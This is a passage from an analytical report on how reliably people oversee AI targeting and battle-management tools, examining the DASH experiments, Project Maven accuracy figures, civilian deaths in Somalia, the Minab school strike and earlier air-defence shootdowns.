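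DASH 3 required whole courses of action, such as planning an airstrike or moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports a much larger advantage for AI.

| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for AI | Under 10 seconds | Under a minute |
| Time for people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
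| Workable plans, AI | "On par" with people; 70% for one algorithm | 97% for the best tool |
| Workable plans, people | No percentage given | 48% |

The task, the data and people's familiarity with the problems also differed, so the jump from "on par" to 97 against 48 per cent doesn't show that the software improved by that much. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, explained the conditions of DASH 3 in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems involving several branches of the armed forces, allowed an hour for them and put the participants under stress. One participant was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same roughly 20 pages of background documents, but people often forgot or misremembered them.

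The company behind the 97 per cent tool had also prepared its data unusually well, standardising all of it, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written passages into a form its software could use. The result therefore shows what AI planning can do with clean data, but is weak evidence of how it performs with incomplete or contradictory data. Measuring how much the cleaning helped would require running the same tool on the original documents.

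The weather problem from DASH 2 also remained largely untested. Henley explains that the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) in DASH 3. But Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

The 97 per cent figure is for the best tool, while the 48 per cent figure is for people's typical performance. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average team, or the best tool with the best team, on problems the people had trained for. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans each percentage is based on, which a fairer comparison would also include. The speed advantage is still too large for these flaws to explain.

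The accounts of DASH 2 also differ on how many options the software produced. The U.S. Department of War reports 30 times more than people produced alone, while The War Zone quotes the general as saying the software produced ten options to the people's three. They may have counted different things. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 per cent of those were workable, about 90 of the 300 were not. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each of the 300 would need two and a half hours to review them, while a crew took 16 minutes to write its own plans. Generating more options saves time only if the software can rank them reliably or the crew needs to check just a few.

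DASH 2 compared crews with and without AI, which is the right way to study joint performance. But the official summary omits how many bad recommendations crews caught and how many good plans they spoiled. The 97 per cent figure in DASH 3 doesn't show this either, because it describes plans the machine generated.

### Training and experience

The cadets' results are encouraging for military training, but they don't show that training caused the difference. The cadets had volunteered, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They also changed their answers after 14 per cent of all recommendations, compared with 23 per cent for the public, so some of their resistance to wrong advice may have been a reluctance to take any advice. Within the combined group, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores significantly predicted who would accept wrong advice.

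Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets' trust as better calibrated, partly because the cadets switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. In this experiment, however, the advice was randomly right or wrong under both labels, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate. Switching more often would have been sensible if the label were true, but the cadets had no way to check it, like a buyer relying on a supplier's accuracy figures.

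In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country experiment, people with the least background in AI changed their answers after about 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that were correct rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people choose which advice to take, although people who know more about AI probably differ in other ways too.

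Swaroop and colleagues could use participants' behaviour in the first half of a session to predict who would rely too heavily on the AI in the second half. Standard personality questions predicted this poorly. An organisation might therefore learn more by testing its operators with some deliberately wrong advice than by giving them a questionnaire.

Experience doesn't remove the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the design of cockpit systems contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. In DASH 3, military staff did badly on problems outside their usual work, so a year spent planning airstrikes may not help someone judge an AI's plan for jamming a radar.

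### From volunteers to real operations

Mistakes in these experiments could not kill anyone. The cadets received a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course points, and the volunteers who played doctors to aliens earned $7, with another $3 for the best performer in each group. Real officers might check more carefully because so much is at stake, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise. But stress may make officers forget facts that would expose an error, as it seems to have done in DASH 3. The laboratory rates could therefore be higher or lower than those in war.

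Another difference is that about half the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, and an army would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong so often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. If its users accept 18 per cent of the wrong ones, about four get through. If months of good advice lead them to accept 90 per cent, 18 get through. The more accurate system may still cause less harm in total, but its human reviewers would add very little protection.

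The advice was also simpler than much of what AI now produces. Participants saw a ranking, a one-word identification or a recommendation with a short reason, whereas a language model can write a page of fluent argument. The longer argument might make a false recommendation more convincing, or it might reveal a bad assumption to a careful reader. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

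The most important difference is that participants in these experiments had evidence they could check the advice against. The aircraft's wings were visible, the aliens' symptoms were on the screen, and the Tomahawk students had the conflicting intelligence. The experiments measure how often people fail to use evidence they already have. US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran, before and after the Minab strike. Users of such a platform may see only what its databases contain. The officer in the port example could have been as careful as the best cadet and still approved the warehouse, because nothing she could see contradicted the advice.

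## Deployed systems: field measurements, audits and surveys

Armies rarely publish how often their AI systems are wrong. Many of the published figures for deployed systems concern Project Maven, the US military programme that has applied computer vision to surveillance imagery since 2017, and the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that grew out of it. Journalists often call both "Maven", so readers can easily attribute a figure for one to the other.

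### Algorithms and platform

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book on Project Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson. The project began with drone video, which Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted to analyse with AI. For a demonstration, a colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The deputy secretary of defense approved the project in April 2017. For its early users, Maven was a set of detection algorithms whose results usually appeared in the program they already used to watch drone video.

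Cukor began working with Palantir and others on a dedicated platform, the Maven Smart System, in 2018, and two years later the Army's 18th Airborne Corps started testing it for targeting. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) calls it a decision-support system. It collects data from many sensors, analyzes the data with algorithms and shows possible targets and friendly forces on a map. It then passes strike requests through the chain of command and can store damage assessments afterwards.

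*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that the platform outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. The platform maps what the algorithm detects, such as a tank, alongside whatever else the army has on file about the location. A detection score measures only the accuracy of those detections. Even a perfect detection algorithm couldn't put a blue outline around a hospital that was missing from the no-strike list.

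The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US military, now runs the Maven programme. Breaking Defense (2025) lists NGA Maven, which it describes as an imagery analysis tool, separately from the Maven Smart System. The armed forces use both widely. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports more than 20,000 active Maven users across more than 35 software tools. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that the platform supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

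Most published measurements of the Maven Smart System cover speed and volume. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson found that more than 179 data feeds now flow into the system, which could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also told GZERO Media that the process is now so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. None of these figures includes an error rate, so we can't tell from them how many of the extra targets were correct.

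The best-known staffing comparison has the same gap. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps matched the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq War with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Kraus quotes an officer who used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession.

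Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The interviewees knew the system well, but many had helped to build it. Probasco aimed to explain how the corps developed the software, not to audit its results. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, and nobody was using deception to protect those targets. Matching the 2003 cell in these exercises is therefore weak evidence of how well 20 people would do against an enemy who was trying to mislead them.

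### Detection accuracy

The most often quoted figures are that Maven correctly identifies about 60 per cent of objects and human analysts 84 per cent. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* attributes both numbers to Bloomberg and the human score to analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The Bloomberg article, by Manson, dates from the end of February 2024, when OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) carried its opening scene, so the tests must be older. Retellings often add a much lower score for snow, which fits the summary's explanation that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate fell elsewhere.

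An unrelated figure of 60 per cent, more than six years older, comes from a trial in the Middle East in which Maven's software analysed video from a small ScanEagle drone. UAS Vision reported that after a few days the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Just over a week into the trial, after several updates, it had reached about 80 per cent. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* attributes the higher figure to the news site Defense One and dates the deployment to December.

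| Time | Setting | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Drone video in the Middle East | About 60% correct at first, about 80% after just over a week |
| Early use | Drone video in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong |
| First generation of models | New terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30% accuracy, at times below 10% |
| Published February 2024 | Tests that also scored analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps | About 60%, against 84% for the analysts |

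The second row comes from Kraus. The third comes from Manson's book, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which notes that the figures below 30 per cent may not describe Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the terrain should have been familiar. If more than half of the detections were still wrong, unfamiliar terrain can't have been the only problem.

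The rows don't form a trend, because they measure different things. One measure is the share of real objects that the software finds, and another is the share of its detections that are correct. Suppose an area has 100 tanks, and the software finds 60 of them but also flags 70 other objects as tanks. It has found 60 per cent of the tanks, but 54 per cent of its 130 detections are wrong. If the enemy then adds 100 decoys and the software flags 60 of them too, it still finds 60 per cent of the tanks, but 68 per cent of its detections are wrong. An army needs both numbers to judge the software, but the public accounts don't give both for any one test.

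Software that scores below human analysts can still help them by finding objects they miss. In the 2024 comparison, analysts missed 16 per cent of objects and Maven missed about 40 per cent. Together they would miss only about 6 per cent if their misses were unrelated, but still 16 per cent if Maven found only what the analysts would have found anyway. The true figure is probably somewhere between. Kraus describes a live raid in Somalia in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. However, people also have to spend time dismissing the software's false detections, and there is no public measure of how long that takes.

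Newer official accounts add little on accuracy. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving its models to "meet or exceed human detection" among the objectives that Maven has helped commands with, but gives no score. MeriTalk reports that the agency has also created an accreditation scheme with criteria for accuracy and reliability. The measured improvement in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* is in latency, the time the software takes to produce detections, which improved by 80 per cent in a year. The official who gave that figure called speed the best way to judge the programme's year.

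The 60 per cent score therefore describes past models, and Maven's current ones may be much better. Some of their weaknesses can be fixed. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The corps tested new versions every 90 days. But the problem remained in 2026, when GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine* reported that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another. Updates every 90 days may keep up with the seasons but be much too slow against an enemy who can change camouflage in an afternoon.

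There is even less evidence on deliberately hidden targets. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) cites a Ukrainian drone developer who says that automatic targeting captures under half of camouflaged targets. This is one practitioner's statement about drones, not a test of Maven, and the percentage depends on how good the camouflage is. But it does concern an opponent who is trying to defeat the software, which is the condition that matters most in war and is hardest to reproduce in an exercise.

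### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

Detection scores don't measure whether a system changes who gets killed. The closest thing to a public before-and-after comparison is *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, November 2026), which examined US strikes in Somalia using records from Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm. Manson had reported that Maven reached Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after it.

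| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average death toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher death toll per strike. Bot Mutiny's summary gives the counts used to calculate deaths per strike.

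The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), a difference of about six percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −4 to +17. Even this calculation treats strikes as independent, which is rarely true within one campaign. The evidence that strikes became more frequent is much stronger than the evidence that each one became more likely to harm civilians.

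These are counts of public allegations, so they omit deaths that nobody reported and civilians whom every source described as militants. Another country's forces may have carried out some of the listed strikes. The totals also depend heavily on which allegations are included. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions in a campaign of almost 19 years, whereas the two minimums in the table add up to 104 in four years. The November analysis probably included strikes with weaker evidence of US responsibility.

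The data collectors also changed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. Airwars (2020) then spent nine months reviewing the record and found significantly more reports of civilian harm than researchers had known about, with up to 280 civilians allegedly killed since 2007. If researchers examine recent strikes more closely than old ones, the count will rise even when the harm doesn't. The review probably reduces this problem because it went back to 2007.

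The changes in strike policy are a much bigger obstacle to blaming Maven. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could plausibly have increased both strikes and civilian deaths even without Maven.

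The looser rules applied to the last nine months of the "before" period and to all of the "after" period, so comparing the two totals mixes their effect with Maven's. Monthly figures would help a little. A jump in the spring of 2017 would suggest that the rules were responsible, since Maven was not yet in use, while a jump that began only in 2018 would be harder to explain by the rules alone. Even that later jump could reflect a new offensive by either side or a change in who had authority to approve strikes.

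Kraus's account gives another reason to doubt that Maven led to additional strikes. The special operators in Somalia at first found it useless and disconnected it. Manson writes that "[i]t may as well have been in a closet". The operators later found some uses for it with a contractor's help. Maven could hardly have caused additional strikes while it was disconnected, but those months count as part of the period after its arrival.

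Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, he considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. He also writes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair objection to claims that the benefits are proven, but a benefit would also go undetected without those records, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died under the looser rules without Maven.

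Supporters of the programme also make an untested counterfactual claim. During the withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who claimed that those people would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. The strike shows that people make deadly mistakes without AI, but not that the algorithms available at the time would have caught this one.

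A better study would need the military's own records of every strike, including whether a Maven detection contributed, which rules applied and what kind of target it was. Researchers could then compare strikes with and without AI in the same months and districts. But commanders might use AI mainly for targets that are hard to see, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. The study would also have to record why each mistaken strike went wrong. Airwars counts people killed and injured, and researchers can't tell from those counts whether the cause was a false detection, an old intelligence report or a decision to accept the risk.

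Shabibi's account of a strike near Barisha, in Syria, shows why that last detail matters. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. A third, a farm worker named Barakat, lost his right arm and said they had been driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. But the software could not identify who was in it, and a higher detection score would not have changed that.

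### The database of foreign military sites

A camera can show that a building exists, but the military usually relies on older intelligence to know what the building is for. The United States keeps much of that information in the Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA) Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation. The DIA began developing a replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), in 2018.

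The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that the old system could not meet current needs. MARS is supposed to do much more, but it has to take in signals, text and imagery, and no single data model can handle them all. The auditors also found that future users of MARS were unsure how the DIA was using their feedback, and recommended a full plan for involving them. The DIA produced one in June 2021, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented.

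To assess how the DIA was managing the replacement, GAO reviewed documents, interviewed officials and attended a meeting with the system's users. It did not audit the data, and its published findings include no sample of entries or estimate of how many were wrong. GAO closed the recommendation because the DIA had written an adequate plan for consulting users. The closure does not show that any records were corrected.

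The Decoder's account has more direct evidence of stale records. Some of the target data that the military held for Syria in the mid-2010s dated back 10 or 20 years. The main target database also has no link to at least two other collections of intelligence, so one analyst's 2019 note about the site in Minab never reached commanders. These findings come from a journalistic investigation, so they establish that serious faults existed but not how common they were. For example, the account doesn't give the share of Syrian target data that was 10 or 20 years old.

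An old entry is not necessarily wrong. A runway stays a runway for decades, whereas a rented warehouse may change hands several times. If 2 per cent of sites changed use each year and nobody updated the entries, about 18 per cent of entries would be wrong after 10 years and about 33 per cent after 20. At 0.2 per cent a year, about 4 per cent would be wrong after 20 years. Estimating an error rate from the age of the Syrian data therefore requires knowing how often each type of site changes use. War probably makes such changes more frequent, since armies leave bases that the enemy knows about and civilians shelter in empty buildings.

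MARS has taken longer than planned. In Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*, the official in charge expected it to be fully operational in early 2026, after which the DIA would retire MIDB. The Decoder reported after the war with Iran began at the end of February 2026 that MIDB was still at the centre of the system and the transition was years behind schedule. When reporters asked about the delay, the DIA did not answer directly and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

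A finished MARS would not automatically fix stale records. It may connect databases that are now separate, so an analyst's warning could reach the people who choose targets. But if engineers copy in the old entries without the date each was last confirmed, the new system will contain the same errors and make them look more convincing, as happened in the port example.

Fewer people may also be available to correct the entries. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven before heading the Pentagon's AI centre, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. The military can check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target through a procedure called target vetting, but this is optional. If the DIA published how often vetting overturned an entry, outsiders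 would have a rough error rate, although it could overstate errors across all entries because officers probably vet the ones they already doubt more often.

A random sample would be better, and it needn't be large. If analysts checked 400 random entries and found 40 wrong, they could estimate the error rate at 10 per cent, give or take about 3 percentage points. They would need to check each entry against an independent source, such as new imagery or a local contact. They should also sample current target lists separately, because errors may be much more common there than in the database as a whole. If each check takes half a working day, ten analysts could finish the first 400 in about a month.

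## Case reports from war: the Minab school strike and two air-defence shootdowns

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab during lessons. One of the outdated entries in the US military's target data described the school as a naval facility. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. Its anonymous sources include officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Many other articles repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

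### How the school stayed on the target list

The school's land was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school had its own entrances and was walled off from the compound. Amnesty International, cited by Livingstone, dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016, which is consistent with the images if builders finished the rest of the work later. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

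The analyst's 2019 note about these changes went into a system with no link to the main target database, where the entry still described an IRGC facility. Staff reviewed the building several times, according to The Decoder, but nobody updated the entry.

In February 2026, US Central Command's planners sought strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the IRGC's navy was a high priority. They loaded the Minab site into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets, and the system returned it as one of the recommended targets for the first day. The site then passed through the remaining stages of review, which in earlier wars involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express, summarising the Bloomberg investigation, reports that confidence in the site's classification as military remained high throughout.

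US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said the order for such a large opening attack had left planners less time to finalize the target list. Preparing a list of proposed targets had taken staff hours in past conflicts, but with Maven they did much of that work in several minutes.

After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon built up teams that map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. No member of Central Command's team reviewed the Minab site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of these teams, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. The cuts were part of the reason, but the command had also decided not to involve the team in planning. The team's review had become routine but was never compulsory, and it is unclear whether the team would have raised questions about the school.

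Counts of the dead differ. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported in March that at least 168 people had died. Minab's prosecutor later counted 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to the Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and says the strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century.

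### Old data, haste or misplaced trust in software

All the main accounts agree that the target data were out of date, but they differ on why nobody caught the error and whether AI made it more or less likely.

In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the analysts who compile target lists, often years before a war. On this view, the analysts had missed changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. AI would probably not have made the mistake, on the same view, because it can take in far more information than people can. The school was not hard to find, since Reuters found it by scanning Iranian business listings.

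The claim that AI could have caught the error is plausible but untested. The AI would also have had to look for evidence against a target without being asked. Albergotti explains that US military AI serves mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site chosen in advance. Reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images, but they are unlikely to request such a check when everyone is confident about the target.

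A fair test would run such software over the whole first-day target list, using only information available before the strike. It would count false alarms as well as the schools the software found, because many real bases also have new walls and football pitches.

The officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry accepted that the intelligence was outdated, but said that compressed planning, the cuts to the civilian-harm teams and too much reliance on the AI in Maven also contributed. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. It isn't clear why they expected this, how many did, or whether any of them handled the Minab site.

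Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from the contract. If so, each side could reasonably have believed that checking for stale entries was the other's job. Palantir has since added a function to re-review the intelligence behind targets.

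All these sources have interests to protect. Palantir sells the software, former officials may want to defend a programme they supported, and officials who describe many small failures make it harder to hold any one person responsible. Their accounts may still be true, and they are compatible on most points. They disagree mainly about what would have prevented the strike.

Haste only partly explains the failure. The school had been visibly separate from the compound for about nine years, and Albergotti reports that the compound had probably been on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades. Because the site was fixed, staff could have checked it long before the order came. A basic check was feasible even in the final days. If an internet search took ten minutes per site, 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours. A team of ten could finish in about 17 hours each, but the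 one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team would need about 21 eight-hour days.

The age of the imagery may explain less of the failure than it seems to. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the walls went up and the play markings appeared. If the date is right and the pictures were sharp enough, they already showed that the site had changed. Newer pictures would have helped only if someone had used them to question the label.

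The repeated reviews also suggest that more checking of the same kind would have achieved little. Reviewers who rely on the same faulty record share its error, as in the three reviews of a stale database described earlier, and their agreement may make everyone more confident. The 2019 note could have exposed the error because the analyst based it on the changes instead of the label.

### What nobody has shown about the software

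No published source shows that Maven malfunctioned, misread the data it had or selected the school without human involvement. The public record also doesn't show whether the screen displayed the age of the entry, whether Maven held any image of the playground, or how much its ranking affected the choice. The Decoder cites reports that Anthropic's Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but doesn't say whether the school was one of them.

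Whether the data alone were at fault depends on these details. Military experts told Albergotti that staff would have removed the entry from the list if it had been labelled "school". Correcting the input would therefore have prevented the strike. But if Maven also held recent pictures of a playground, or displayed the old label as though it were current, the software's design would be at fault too, even though the software worked as its makers intended.

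Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether officers carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Requiring vetting might help if officers skipped it, but if they vetted the school and it still passed as a target, the vetting itself needs to change. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's former head, said there was no excuse for a command's failure to verify its intelligence.

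### The UN finding and the unreleased Pentagon report

In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that US forces were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

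The mission also concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building, and it rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray, according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), published on the anti-war site Antiwar.com. This is compatible with the officials' account of an outdated record, because planners can deliberately aim at a building without knowing that it is a school.

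The UN mission also said the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it adequately. This is harder to fit with that account. A stale label would make such a report more believable, since a commander might well visit an IRGC base. But if the report was the reason for striking the building that day, two data defects led to the attack. In that case, updating the database might have prevented it only if planners had believed the new entry over the report. The public evidence doesn't show how much the report mattered.

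The finding of recklessness also seems to conflict with the reports that reviewers were highly confident. Both could be true if the officers who approved the target had no doubts, while other parts of the military knew that many of its records were old and few people were left to check them. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, so it had to reach its conclusion without American help. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is also lower than the standard for a criminal conviction.

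The Pentagon's full report could answer some of these questions, but it was still unreleased as of 20 October 2026, although officials told Bloomberg it had been nearly complete for several months. President Trump at one point blamed Iran for the strike. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) says NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible.

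In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. When a reporter asked Hegseth on 20 October what he would say to the families, he replied that the investigation was continuing and "when it's time to release it, we will" (Rupar, 2026). A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but that deadline would not start while the Pentagon still described the investigation as unfinished.

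### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

Official inquiries into two older cases have been published. Both cases involved automated air-defence systems that followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data as modern AI does. But these systems also had to identify objects from imperfect signals while people waited to act on the answer.

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base there, killing both crew members. A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a computer that classifies whatever the radar detects. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft appeared to the Patriot's crew to be flying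 straight at them.

One reason was that the Tornado did not reply to the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) query. In this system, a transponder on a military aircraft replies to coded radio signals. The board thought the Tornado most likely did not reply because of a power failure in its equipment. The battery also could not use one of the two types of code meant for identifying coalition aircraft, because nobody had loaded it.

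The other reason was the computer's rules for recognising hostile missiles, which were based on flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Engineers had set the criteria broadly enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land in Kuwait matched them. The board said the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

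Correcting either fault would probably have prevented the shootdown. A transponder reply would have identified the Tornado as friendly, so missing data were a cause. The software's classification was also a cause, because with narrower rules the computer could have classified the Tornado correctly even without a reply.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft returning.

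Treating silence as a sign of hostility was especially risky in that war because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot units had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the transponder had failed to reply on one sortie in 1,000, there would have been about 41 silent friendly flights, more than four for every ballistic missile engaged. The comparison shows that a missing reply was weak evidence of an enemy, but it doesn't give the chance of a shootdown, because most of those aircraft would never have flown near a Patriot battery or matched a missile's flight path.

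### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, believed the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack.

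The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its data on tape, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators could compare the recordings with the crew's accounts. According to the tapes, the aircraft was climbing steadily along a commercial air route and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members had reported a military code and said the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

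The military code may have come from a real signal. The sailor identifying the aircraft had first pointed his equipment at the airport and probably failed to move it as the airliner flew away. The equipment could then have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, and he attributed that reply to the airliner.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Fogarty's report suggested that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" had played a major role, as sailors who expected an attack interpreted what they saw to fit. The displays made this easier because they gave altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so a sailor had to compare one reading with the next during a battle. Later analysts also pointed out that the computers had changed the airliner's track number, and that its old number had gone to another aircraft that was descending. Anyone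 who looked up the old number would have received accurate information about the other aircraft, but it has not been established that anyone did.

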